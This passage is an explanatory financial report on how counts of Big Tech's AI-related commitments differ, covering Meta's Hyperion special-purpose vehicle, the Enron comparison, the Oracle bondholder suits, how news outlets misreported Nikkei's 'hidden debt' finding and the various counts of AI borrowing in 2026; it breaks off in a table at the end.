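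### Why the totals run from $662 billion to $3.2 trillion

Several organisations published their own totals after Nikkei did. The amounts below are in trillions of dollars, and a dash means the total has no separate figure for that category.

| Count | Published in 2026 | Companies | Leases | Purchases | Guarantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | Five | 0.66 | – | – | 0.66 |
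| Nikkei | July | Five | 0.82 | 0.83 | – | 1.65 |
| Moody's | July | Hyperscalers | 1.2, probably including leases already begun | – | – | 1.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | August | Seven | 1.1 | 1.7 | – | About 3 |
| KBRA | August | Seven | – | – | Included in total | 3.2 |
| Moody's | September | Five | Over 1 | 1.57 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| Bloomberg | October | Five | 1.3 | 1.9 | – | 3.2 |
| Federal Reserve | November | Seven | Over 1 | Over 2, including guarantees | – | Over 3 |

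Much of the range comes from which categories are counted. In September, Moody's gave earlier figures of $528 billion for purchase commitments and $51 billion for guarantees, according to 杨 in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*. If those figures also date from the end of 2025, adding them to the $662 billion Moody's reported in February would give about $1.24 trillion for the same companies and date.

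The total changed even more over time. For the same five companies and three categories, it more than doubled from $1.24 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Purchase commitments alone rose to $1.57 trillion. Moody's analysts said the speed of the increase deserved attention as well as the amount, but added that not all of the commitments would lead to cash payments.

Morgan Stanley, KBRA and the US Federal Reserve also counted the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from filings dated close to the end of June and got $3.18 trillion, about $0.4 trillion more than Moody's found at the five hyperscalers. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts could explain most of the gap. Some of that spending overlaps with the hyperscalers' orders, because Nvidia buys memory and manufacturing capacity to make chips they have already ordered. Counting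 both is reasonable when judging the risk to each company, but it overstates what the group will spend on data centres.

Even counts of the same seven companies differ. Morgan Stanley found $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, and Cape Fear Advisors found $1.93 trillion. KBRA (2026), which included cloud agreements and the maximum amount of any guarantee, found about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. Guarantees are particularly hard to count. Moody's put them at $137 billion for the five companies, while the amounts Cape Fear Advisors listed for the same five add up to about $83 billion.

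Bloomberg's total exceeded $3 trillion for only five companies, as Stanciuc reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). The total was this high mainly because Bloomberg had newer figures. It used each company's latest results, except for Microsoft's purchase and construction commitments, which dated from June. Alphabet's commitments had passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year earlier, and Meta's had passed $800 billion, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Bloomberg described the total as future spending and excluded existing debt and leases that had already begun. Like Nikkei, it included some purchases unrelated to data centres.

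The Federal Reserve was careful about the word "debt". Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described the $3 trillion in commitments as a "potential maximum nominal value", meaning that it assumes guarantees will pay out in full and does not discount payments due decades from now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that Barr expected the seven companies' on-balance-sheet debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. That would be almost four dollars of commitments for every dollar of debt, but the Federal Reserve warned that the two were "not directly comparable".

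## Whether the obligations are hidden, and the comparison with Enron

A "hidden" obligation may be one the company never disclosed, one it disclosed but left off the balance sheet, or one it disclosed where few people look. Only undisclosed obligations would make the five companies resemble Enron, and the Nikkei total appears to include none, since Leung rebuilt all of it from public filings within two days.

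However, the whole total is off the balance sheet, and some of it takes effort to find. In Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026, the balance sheet on page 6 has a line for "Commitments and contingencies" with no amount next to it. The amounts are in a note on page 19, which anyone can read free on the SEC's website, and they add up to nearly three times the $151.6 billion of total liabilities on the balance sheet.

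"Hidden" is defensible if it means hard for a casual reader to find, which was Nikkei's concern. It is misleading if it means hidden from professional investors, who had Moody's count of the leases five months before Nikkei's article. "Off-balance-sheet" would have been accurate for both groups without suggesting concealment.

Some disclosures are also more up to date than they first appear. Meta's second-quarter report, filed on 30 July, included about $68 billion of data-centre leases signed that month, after the quarter had ended, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026).

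The information the companies do withhold is mostly about how risky the contracts are. Meta doesn't name the cloud provider from which it may have to buy another $14.72 billion of capacity. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* that Oracle has never disclosed the dollar value of OpenAI's share of its $664 billion order backlog. Investors can therefore learn how much Oracle has promised to pay for data centres, but not how much of the money for those payments depends on OpenAI.

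### How Meta financed Hyperion

Much of the suspicion about hidden debt comes from special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta announced the deal in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they split the $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. The money pays for the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections.

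Meta gave the venture its land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling debt to PIMCO and other bond investors.

The venture's debt and its development costs are both about $27 billion, so they are easy to confuse. Meta used the figure for the costs, while City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* used it for the borrowing. Blue Owl's 80% share of the costs is $21.6 billion, so the debt seems to cover something more, perhaps interest due before Meta starts paying rent.

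Meta's $12.3 billion rent commitment covers only the first four years of the lease, from 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can extend the lease to a total of 20 years, which would cost about $62 billion if the rent stayed the same.

Four years of rent would repay less than half of the debt, so the lenders needed protection in case Meta left in 2033. Meta's $28 billion residual value guarantee provides that protection for the first 16 years of operations, though the guaranteed value declines over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee was decisive in a bidding war among lenders.

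Meta puts its maximum loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion, which is more than the campus costs to build. The figure combines the initial rent, the full guarantee, the $2.37 billion value of Meta's stake and its remaining contributions to construction, which must be about $3.3 billion. Meta could lose that much only if it paid four years of rent and left, and the campus turned out to be worthless. That is very unlikely, but Meta kept much of the risk even though its stake is only 20%.

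### Who has to record the debt

Accountants call an entity like the Hyperion venture a variable interest entity (VIE), because ownership shares alone don't show who controls it or who bears its risks. A company that consolidates a VIE adds all of the VIE's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. It must do this if it both has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the VIE's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant.

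Meta could clearly bear significant losses, so the accounting depended on whether it controlled the venture's most important decisions. Meta judged that these would be about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with later tenants or selling individual buildings. It concluded that it does not control those decisions and so does not have to record the venture's debt.

There is a reasonable case for this. If the contracts already settle the rent and most of the construction cost, the investors' returns will depend largely on what the campus is worth after Meta leaves. But Meta manages the construction and the property, will be the only tenant, and alone decides whether to renew. Its decision to stay or go may matter more than anything the other owners do afterwards. Iacone reports in *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron*, for Bloomberg Law, that Meta's auditors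 highlighted the "significant judgment" involved.

If Meta had reached the opposite conclusion, it would have had to add about $27 billion of debt to its balance sheet, increasing its long-term debt at the end of March by 46%, from $58.7 billion to about $86 billion.

City AM reported that Meta is paying roughly $6.5 billion in extra financing costs to keep the borrowing off its books. City AM did not explain the calculation, but simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). An extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion costs $270 million a year, or $6.48 billion over 24 years. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, those payments are worth about $3.7 billion today. If the venture repays some of the bonds early, the difference in interest rates would have to be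 more than one percentage point for the extra cost to reach $6.5 billion.

City AM called this "a costly accounting choice", but the extra cost also gave Meta the option to leave the campus after four years. If Meta had sold the bonds itself, it would owe the full amount however little it needed the campus. The guarantee makes the option much less valuable, though, because leaving would cost the most in a slump, when Meta would most want to leave. Meta therefore probably paid at least part of the extra cost for a smaller debt figure.

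A week after Nikkei's article, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds will own 80%, the leases again have an initial term of four years, and Meta will guarantee a value of about $13 billion. Meta disclosed the size of the debt, $12.5 billion, in its press release, which suggests it was not trying to hide the borrowing.

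### Where the vehicles meet the Nikkei total

The Nikkei total counts what the technology companies have agreed to pay, so it leaves out the debt that an SPV owes to its lenders. The two are connected because the SPV uses the rent it receives from the company to pay those lenders.

| Hyperion, March 2026 | $ billion | On Meta's balance sheet | In the Nikkei total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's stake | 2.4 | Yes, as an investment | No |
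| Meta's remaining contributions | About 3.3 | No | Unclear |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 | No | Very probably |
| Meta's guarantee, at most | About 28 | No | No |
| Debt owed to the venture's lenders | About 27 | No | No |

Meta does not list the Hyperion rent separately within its $182.88 billion of uncommenced leases, but the lease fits that category. If that figure includes the rent, the Nikkei total includes about 27% of Meta's maximum loss on Hyperion and none of the lenders' $27 billion.

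The Next Web was therefore wrong to say the $1.65 trillion sits in off-balance-sheet vehicles "Enron used to hide debt". About half of it is purchase commitments, which don't need such a vehicle, and a company can also lease a building from an ordinary developer without one. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets through SPVs and similar structures. That is about 7% of the Nikkei total, although the two figures measure different things at different dates.

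The BIS economists' March analysis is often more useful for understanding the dangers of SPVs than for assessing the Nikkei total, because they used "shadow borrowing" to mean the vehicles' debt. They observed that a company using an SPV replaces immediate capital expenditure with operating expenses spread over many years. At Hyperion, Meta avoids most of a $27 billion construction bill and will instead pay about $3.1 billion a year in rent. This makes Meta's debt look smaller, along with its capital expenditure during construction.

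BIS economists also described how a problem at one vehicle could spread. An SPV whose loans fall due before it has earned enough rent must borrow again, possibly when lenders are nervous. Hyperion is fairly safe from this because its bonds run until about 2049, when Meta's longest possible lease would also end. But the guarantee expires around 2045, so for roughly the last four years lenders would depend on Meta staying or the campus keeping its value.

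Lenders can also all pull back at once. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, tend to lend freely in good times and cut back in bad ones, and banks also provide credit to the vehicles. If several technology companies left their data centres during a slump, they would have to pay out on their guarantees just as new loans became hard to get, even if none of them had concealed anything.

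### What Enron did and how the rules changed

Enron used off-balance-sheet entities to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of debt from investors and lenders, Iacone writes. Under the accounting practice of the time, a company could leave such an entity off its books if independent investors controlled the entity and put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. An entity with $100 million of assets could have $97 million of debt and $3 million of outside equity, and the company that set it up would report none of the debt.

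Oliver notes in *Nvidia's $500 Billion Deal Has an Enron Problem* that Enron failed even that test with a partnership called Chewco. Outsiders had supposedly invested about $11 million in Chewco, but an Enron partnership had secretly put up cash to back more than half of it. Enron should have included Chewco's debts in its accounts from 1997.

Enron used other vehicles to disguise losses. These vehicles were obliged to compensate Enron if its investments fell in value, but they relied mainly on Enron's own shares to pay. When the investments and the shares fell together, the vehicles could not cover the losses. Enron avoided reporting almost $1 billion of losses this way. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, made millions from partnerships that he managed and that did business with Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and several executives went to prison.

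Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' accounts. The act also required the SEC to demand more disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, introduced the VIE rules in 2003. At first, the company that bore most of a vehicle's expected losses generally had to consolidate it. In 2009, after the financial crisis, FASB replaced that test with the current one, which depends on power over the vehicle and exposure to significant losses or benefits.

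The change may have helped Meta. Its guarantee covers so much of the possible fall in Hyperion's value that the company might have had to consolidate the venture under the 2003 test.

Later lease rules, which took effect for public companies in 2019, brought most leases onto the balance sheet once they begin and required companies to describe significant leases that have not begun. Nikkei could find the $821.4 billion of uncommenced leases because of that requirement. But in 2020 the SEC stopped requiring a table, introduced after Enron, in which most companies listed their future payments on debt, leases and purchases by the year they were due. If the SEC had kept it, the retail investors Nikkei worried about could have looked up those payments in one place.

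| | Enron | Meta and Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money | An Enron partnership secretly backed much of the outside investment in Chewco | Blue Owl's funds own 80%, and PIMCO and others lent to the project |
| Control | Enron's finance chief managed partnerships that dealt with Enron | Blue Owl's funds hold the majority, but Meta manages the construction and property |
| Source of repayment | In some vehicles, mainly Enron's own shares | Meta's rent, its guarantee and the value of the campus |
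| Disclosure | Enron concealed the facts that mattered most | Meta reports its stake, rent, guarantee and maximum loss |
| Accounting | Broke the rules, and Enron had to correct years of results | A judgement that Meta's auditors highlighted |
| The company's own business | Enron used vehicles to inflate its profits | Meta made $22.9 billion of operating profit in one quarter |

Hyperion most resembles Enron's vehicles in how investors get their money back. Enron's vehicles depended on Enron staying financially healthy, and Hyperion's lenders depend heavily on Meta. The difference is that Hyperion's lenders know about this dependence and asked for a guarantee.

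The contracts in the Nikkei total resemble Enron's vehicles even less. A company that orders servers from an outside supplier and reports the order in the notes to its financial statements is not using a secret partnership or disguising its own money as the supplier's.

### What the comparison is good for

The analyst Gil Luria told Bloomberg Law that Enron's crime was hiding its special purpose vehicles (SPVs), not having them. Airlines, property developers and power companies all use separate entities to finance expensive assets, so the existence of an SPV is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

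In the same Bloomberg Law report, the accounting consultant Tom Selling asked what would happen if one of the technology companies were "a house of cards" and were using the accepted accounting to prop itself up. The rules let strong and weak companies keep similar vehicles off their books, which would make their balance sheets less useful to investors for telling them apart. Meta's profits make it unlikely to be such a company. Selling's concern applies better to companies with heavy debts and few customers, which is partly why bondholders have targeted Oracle.

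In *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?*, Gene Marks (2026), an accountant and columnist, told readers not to call the companies Enron, arguing that they disclose their obligations, that data centres are real assets and that demand for computing is strong. The article compared the SPVs with the partnerships that Centocor, a biotechnology company and former client of Marks, used in the 1980s and early 1990s. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into such partnerships to develop drugs. Some of the drugs failed, but the stock market did not panic, because many investors had shared the risk.

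Marks is right about disclosure, which is the main difference from Enron. The Centocor example is less reassuring, partly because Hyperion alone has about $27 billion of debt. Meta has also promised to make up losses for Hyperion's investors, a protection that investors in a drug partnership usually didn't have if the drug failed. The Hyperion arrangement therefore spreads less of the risk than it seems to.

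Marks also cites a North American vacancy rate of 1.4% as evidence of demand. But a data centre counts as occupied once a technology company has leased it, so the rate shows that the hyperscalers want the space. It is weak evidence of whether their own customers will pay enough to cover the rent.

Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that companies forecast to spend over $600 billion in a year can hardly be trying to hide their ambitions. They are open about those ambitions, but their guarantees can still be hard to follow. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell worried more about complexity, which together with borrowing and opacity has fed earlier bubbles. To learn what Meta could lose on Hyperion, an investor has to find its $28 billion guarantee in a note titled "Non-Marketable Equity Investments", which doesn't mention a guarantee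 in its title.

Global Crossing, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002, may be a more useful precedent than Enron. It exchanged network capacity with other carriers in deals that made demand look stronger. The SEC alleged that its filings did not make clear that the deals were reciprocal and that its results increasingly depended on them. The company settled an investor lawsuit for $325 million. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* that a company can follow the accounting rules and still mislead investors if it leaves out facts they need. For AI companies, those facts include how much revenue comes from customers that rely on funding from their suppliers.

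### The lawsuits against Oracle

The most serious accusation of concealment concerns plans and customers, which the Nikkei total doesn't include. In January 2026, the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle in a New York state court on behalf of investors who had bought $18 billion of its bonds in September 2025. The pension plan claimed that Oracle had not told investors it needed to raise a "significant amount of additional debt", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026).

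The timing matters to their case because Oracle had signed a five-year contract to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing power about two weeks before the sale. Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026) reported that investors felt blindsided when, seven weeks after the sale, Oracle took out another $38 billion in loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve the contract.

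Oracle had warned buyers that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". The bondholders argue that "may" was misleading because Oracle was already planning to borrow.

Accounts differ on whose debt the $38 billion is. City AM lists it among deals that move data-centre investment off Oracle's balance sheet, while Ehsan describes the loans as Oracle's. If an outside developer was the borrower, Oracle could argue that it had not taken on the debt. The bondholders could answer that the developer would have to repay it from Oracle's rent.

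They also accuse Oracle of concealing its "heavy dependence" on OpenAI, which they allege accounted for about $300 billion, or 66%, of the $455.3 billion order backlog that Oracle reported for August 2025. Oracle had attributed the jump in its backlog to "certain significant cloud contracts". According to a pension fund's complaint that The Next Web (2026) described in July, management pointed to that backlog when investors objected to Oracle's spending plans.

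A second case, *Barrows v. Oracle*, began in federal court in Delaware in February. Connor and colleagues report that it also concerns Oracle's disclosures about AI spending and its growing reliance on revenue from OpenAI.

On 2 December, Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the New York case. According to one reading of the decision, relayed by Ehsan, Borrok wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about where the backlog came from. He did not decide whether the allegations are true. Oracle had not commented on the ruling by 3 December.

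The bondholders are suing under the Securities Act of 1933, so they generally need to show only that the offering documents contained an important misstatement or omission. They do not have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead anyone, so a win would not amount to a finding of fraud like Enron's. The defendants include Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, and 16 banks that helped sell the bonds. The two sides are now moving towards exchanging documents, which could make public how much of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI.

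## How news outlets reported the finding

Nikkei's headline called the five companies' debts "hidden", meaning that investors could not easily see them. Within a day, other outlets were writing that the companies were "hiding" the debts, which accuses them of concealment. Some of these outlets added further down that the contracts were legal and disclosed, so people who read only the headline got a harsher story than those who finished the article.

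The first reports were milder. Semafor's *Concerns grow over AI giants’ hidden debts* (2026) appeared on the morning of 21 July, New York time. It said the companies' financial statements had "revealed" the debt, which implies that the companies had published it. *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, from the telecoms news service Telecompaper, referred to "long-term commitments", a more accurate term than Nikkei's.

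The Next Web went much further the same day. Its headline described the companies as "hiding" the money with "the trick that toppled Enron", although the article ended by saying that nothing was illegal and that anyone willing to dig could find the disclosures. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) called the debt "technically disclosed" in its subtitle but "undisclosed" in its first paragraph.

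Tangermann (2026), in *AI Companies Are Trying to Hide a Staggering Amount of Debt*, an article for the news site *Futurism*, also suggested that the companies hid the debt deliberately. The article mentioned neither the notes to the accounts nor the legality of the accounting. TechRadar's *Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Oracle 'are hiding an estimated $1.65 trillion'* put the accusation in quotation marks, as if Nikkei had made it, but the quoted words exactly match part of a sentence in Tangermann's article. TechRadar also used the same expert quotation and closed with the same point about the coming quarterly results, so its article was probably based on Tangermann's account of the study.

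Coverage from the following week was more careful about suggesting that the debt was secret. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* referred to what Nikkei "called 'hidden debts'". In an opinion piece for The Wire, an Indian news site, the entrepreneur Pravin Kaushal wrote that the debt was "not even hidden, in the sense of being concealed". In *Fortune*, Ma described it as "not totally hidden", but the headline included the phrase "hidden borrowing".

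| Outlet | Date | Wording | Legal and disclosed? | What it added | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | 21 July | "Hidden debts" | Says financial statements "revealed" the debt | A rebound in technology shares | Calls the whole total debt |
| The Next Web | 21 July | "Hiding" | Says both | Enron in the headline, and figures for Nvidia, which Nikkei did not study | Puts the whole total in off-balance-sheet vehicles |
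| TechSpot | 22 July | "Hiding", "undisclosed" | Says both, but contradicts itself | A $3 trillion "total debt", and Oracle's credit downgrade | Treats every liability and commitment as debt |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 July | "Hidden debt", in quotation marks | Says both | "Technically not debt" | Says most of the total is owed to data-centre operators |
| Tangermann, *Futurism* | 22 July | "Trying to hide" | Says neither | A warning from an accounting consultant | Says the companies use vehicles "like Enron" |
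| TechRadar | July | "Hiding", "concealing" | Says legal "when applied correctly" | Little | Places the debts outside the financial statements |
| Axios | 27 July | "Called 'hidden debts'" | Says accounting rules allow it | Signs of worry in the bond market | Mentions leases but not purchases |
| The Wire | 28 July | "Not even hidden" | Says both | Figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | Two of the three figures are far off |
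| Ma, *Fortune* | 31 July | "Hidden borrowing", "not totally hidden" | Says both | Moody's $1.2 trillion count | Calls the commitments borrowing |

### Errors that came from Nikkei

The most common error began with Nikkei, where Yamada called $1.35 trillion of total liabilities "debt". The Next Web, TechSpot, Tom's Hardware, Tangermann, The Wire and Ma all repeated the comparison. Telecompaper nearly reversed the labels, calling the future commitments "liabilities" and the actual liabilities "reported debt". These writers could not have spotted the problem from Nikkei's article alone and would have had to check five balance sheets, as Leung did.

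*不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (倪, 2026), a summary written for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, correctly described the $1.35 trillion as 负债, the Chinese accounting term for liabilities, though perhaps by accident. Japanese accountants write the same word as 負債, but in everyday Japanese it can also mean debt. The Chinese technology site IT之家 credited the study to Nikkei's Japanese-language newspaper, so the mistake may have begun when somebody translated the word into English. This is only a guess, but it would explain why a financial newspaper made such a basic error.

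Adding the two figures seemed natural once both had the same label. TechSpot reported that, by Nikkei's estimates, the companies had amassed "roughly $3 trillion in total debt". They had borrowed $430 billion, about a seventh of that. Benzinga's *Big Tech's Off-Balance-Sheet AI Debt Reportedly Tops $1.65 Trillion* (2026) also added the figures but called the result "total obligations", which is fair because unpaid bills and signed contracts are both obligations.

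The label also led to a figure for Meta that doesn't match its accounts. Tom's Hardware and The Wire both gave its recorded debt as $140 billion, exactly a third of the $420 billion of commitments, so they or an earlier source probably calculated it by dividing the commitments by three. Meta's long-term debt at the end of March was less than half that amount.

Tom's Hardware also calculated that the hidden debt was 122% of the debt on the balance sheets. That figure understated the finding, because the commitments were almost four times the companies' borrowings.

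The Next Web and TechSpot also concluded from Nikkei's numbers that balance sheets show less than half of what the companies owe, since $1.35 trillion is 45% of $3 trillion. This claim is more defensible than the figures behind it. The leases that have not yet started would be worth very roughly $568 billion if the companies recorded them today. The companies' $430 billion in borrowings would then be 43% of borrowings and these leases combined. With Moody's broader measure of debt, about $586 billion, the visible share would be 51%. It would be smaller if some purchase commitments also counted as debt-like.

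Nikkei also used "debt" loosely, applying it to the commitments themselves. Of the early outlets in the table, only Tom's Hardware objected, writing that the obligations are "technically not debt" but behave like it. That description fits the leases better than the chip orders. Ma went further than Nikkei, changing "debt" to "borrowing" and writing that the bond tally understated the borrowing behind the AI boom. This is true of the loans that special purpose vehicles take out, but Nikkei's total excludes them.

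### Errors added in the retelling

The Next Web, Tangermann and TechRadar attributed the whole $1.65 trillion to special purpose vehicles, although Nikkei did not. The Next Web described companies packaging "the debt for chips, servers, and power" into separate entities. The Wire correctly listed GPU contracts and ordinary leases, but then described Meta's venture with Blue Owl and told readers to multiply that structure across five companies to reach the total.

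The writers had probably merged two stories. Nikkei used Hyperion as an example, and Iacone had recently written for Bloomberg Law about special purpose vehicles and Enron. The Next Web, Tangermann and TechRadar all quoted Iacone's report, which dealt with only one way of financing data centres.

Tom's Hardware made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it said the hidden debt came mostly from promises to data-centre operators, though leases that had not begun made up only 49.8% of the total. Axios also mentioned only leases, and wrote that companies "can" keep them off the balance sheet. In fact, the rules require companies to leave an unfinished building's rent out of their lease liabilities.

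TechSpot added several errors of its own:

- It credited the study to "Japanese market analysts", although Nikkei's journalists had done it.
- It compared Meta's hidden debt with what Meta had disclosed in its "FY 2026 financial statement". Meta's 2026 financial year still had more than five months to run.
- It said that a $27 billion investment by Blue Owl in Hyperion "never appeared" in Meta's earnings report. The $27 billion was the venture's whole development cost, not Blue Owl's share of it, and Meta's quarterly filing describes the venture.

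The first two mistakes soon reappeared in Hong Kong. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞) item *AI丨美國五大科企AI隱形債務 被曝達1.65萬億美元* credited Japanese market analysts, cited Meta's results for the 2026 financial year and called the debt undisclosed. Like TechSpot, it then said that the companies disclose most of the debt in notes to their filings. The two newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same mistakes independently.

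The errors in The Wire's figures are harder to notice because the total almost exactly matches Nikkei's. Kaushal gave about $350 billion each for Amazon and Microsoft and $250 billion for Alphabet, which makes $1.64 trillion with Meta and Oracle. Kaushal said these three figures were estimates based on the "pattern" at Meta and Oracle, but Alphabet had already reported $408.0 billion in its filing for March. The Microsoft estimate was close to Leung's figure of $338.7 billion, but the Amazon estimate was about $140 billion too high.

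| $ billion | The Wire | Filings and Leung's totals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 250 | 408 | −158 |
| Microsoft | 350 | 339 | +11 |
| Amazon | 350 | About 210 | About +140 |

Nikkei's paywall may have made some of these mistakes more likely. Leung paid $18 to read the whole article and contrasted this with checking a screenshot or a social media summary. Many people who repeated the number had probably seen only an extract.

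### How Enron reached the headlines

Tom's Hardware attributed the Enron comparison to Nikkei, and two other summaries support that. ServerNews' *Американские ИИ-гиганты задолжали гораздо больше, чем отражено в их отчётности* (2026), published in Russian on 21 July, retold Nikkei's article and ended with Enron's bankruptcy. 倪 also mentioned Enron, but said it was fundamentally different from the technology companies. Three outlets working in different languages are unlikely to have added the same comparison by coincidence.

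It is unclear whether Nikkei also made the qualification. ServerNews left it out and presented Enron as a sad precedent. Tom's Hardware gave its own version, saying the technology companies were not committing fraud but were using "a similar mechanism". If Nikkei did make it, The Next Web turned a qualified warning into a headline about a shared trick. The Next Web's article also quoted Gil Luria's remark about Enron's crime, which is a good argument against that headline.

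TechRadar wrote that analysts had begun "drawing direct parallels" with Enron. It quoted only one expert, Tom Selling, whose "house of cards" warning doesn't mention Enron. TechSpot, Axios, The Wire and Ma covered the finding without mentioning Enron.

### Responses and corrections

News outlets varied in how much of the companies' response they reported. The Wire reported only that all five had declined to comment. Tom's Hardware and IT之家 reported Matt Garman's defence of Amazon's investments and the $1.45 trillion order backlog. The Next Web said in one clause that the companies expected future earnings to cover the bills. TechSpot, Tangermann and TechRadar left out the companies' case.

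The backlog was only a partial answer anyway, because it covered neither Meta nor Oracle.

Critics of the industry treated the figure as proof of misconduct. The technology writer Ed Zitron called it "a corporate scandal" and said there should be "a shareholder riot", Benzinga reported on 23 July. The companies had told shareholders how much they had promised to spend, though shareholders may well object to the amount. A reader of Tom's Hardware commented that the accounting was at best "deceptive to investors". Another reader, who claimed to be a retired accountant, correctly explained that a contract stays off the balance sheet until one side has begun to perform it, but overstated the point by adding that nobody has a legally enforceable obligation until then. A signed contract generally binds both sides before anything changes hands, which is why cancelling one can cost money.

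Leung's fact-check appeared on the same day as Zitron's remarks and showed that $1.35 trillion was the wrong figure for debt. It seems to have reached fewer people than the original claim. The Wire still described the $1.35 trillion as debt five days later, and Ma did the same three days after that.

By late August, Axios was describing Morgan Stanley's count more clearly. It called about $3 trillion "commitments" and separately listed $770 billion of debt and leases already on the books. But its headline said AI spending was "bigger than you think", even though some of those commitments are for equipment already in the companies' spending plans.

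Morgan Stanley's $3 trillion figure was also easy to confuse with TechSpot's. Morgan Stanley counted only commitments, at seven companies, while TechSpot added together the liabilities and commitments of five. Anyone who saw both articles could have thought that a bank had confirmed TechSpot's $3 trillion of "total debt".

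## What "nearly $500 billion" of borrowing in 2026 counts

In the second half of 2026, several articles about Big Tech's borrowing used a figure of about $500 billion. The figure very likely comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and it covers many more borrowers than the five companies. Axios reported on 27 July that Goldman had counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans worldwide since January, compared with an estimated $322 billion for all of 2025. Goldman Sachs (2026) rounded this to "nearly $500 billion" in its introduction to a podcast episode recorded on 3 August. Goldman's figure counts money that borrowers have raised, while the Nikkei total adds up contracts.

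Amanda Lynam, who leads Goldman's credit strategy research, said on the podcast that the hyperscalers had issued $194 billion in 2026, only 40% of the nearly $500 billion total. The rest of the industry, including data-centre projects and companies with weaker credit ratings, issued the other $295 billion or so.

The podcast's host, Allison Nathan, asked what would happen if the hyperscalers reached the limit of what the US bond market could comfortably hold. Goldman put that limit at about $510 billion of additional hyperscaler debt. The episode therefore contains two figures of roughly $500 billion, one for how much the whole AI industry had borrowed and one for how much more the hyperscalers could borrow.

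Later articles tied the figure more closely to the largest companies. In August, cnyes' *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* (2026), a repost from the financial news site Benzinga, had a $500 billion AI borrowing spree in its headline and opened with the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, with Goldman's $489 billion further down. In October, The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, said the tech sector had borrowed around $500 billion in nine months, "as Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others" raised money. An AI-generated summary on the same page attributed the sum to "tech giants like" those four and started the period in 2024. Microsoft doesn't seem to have sold any bonds in 2026 until the end of October.

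### The competing counts

Counts for the large technology companies alone vary. Murugaboopathy (2026), reporting for Reuters, counted $194 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle up to 7 July. Ma reported S&P Global's count of $225 billion, which also included Nvidia and other related companies. Nvidia's bonds could explain most of the $31 billion difference. Figures from cnyes suggest that Nvidia and the rocket and AI company SpaceX had together sold about $50 billion of bonds by August.

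Another S&P division, Market Intelligence, counted $302 billion for the five companies, but this included new shares. If the bonds in that total match Reuters' count, about $108 billion of it was shares, which companies don't have to repay.

Bank of America looked at AI fundraising in general. It found that companies had raised $456 billion for AI in public markets by August, including $309 billion of investment-grade debt, according to Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem for the Stock* (2026). The $456 billion total is close enough to Goldman's figure to be mistaken for it, but it includes share sales.

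Two counts from the spring were lower, mainly because they covered less of the year. Morgan Stanley put AI-related debt worldwide at $236 billion by the end of May, according to The Motley Fool's *Investors Are Growing Wary of AI-Related Debt* (2026). Around the same time, the bond manager PIMCO (2026) counted $136 billion of hyperscaler debt that qualified for the main bond indexes, plus $58 billion tied to data centres. PIMCO's total of $194 billion happens to match Reuters' total for four companies, but the two measure different things.

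| Count | Borrowers | What it includes | Period in 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMCO | Hyperscalers | Bonds eligible for the main indexes | To about May | 136 |
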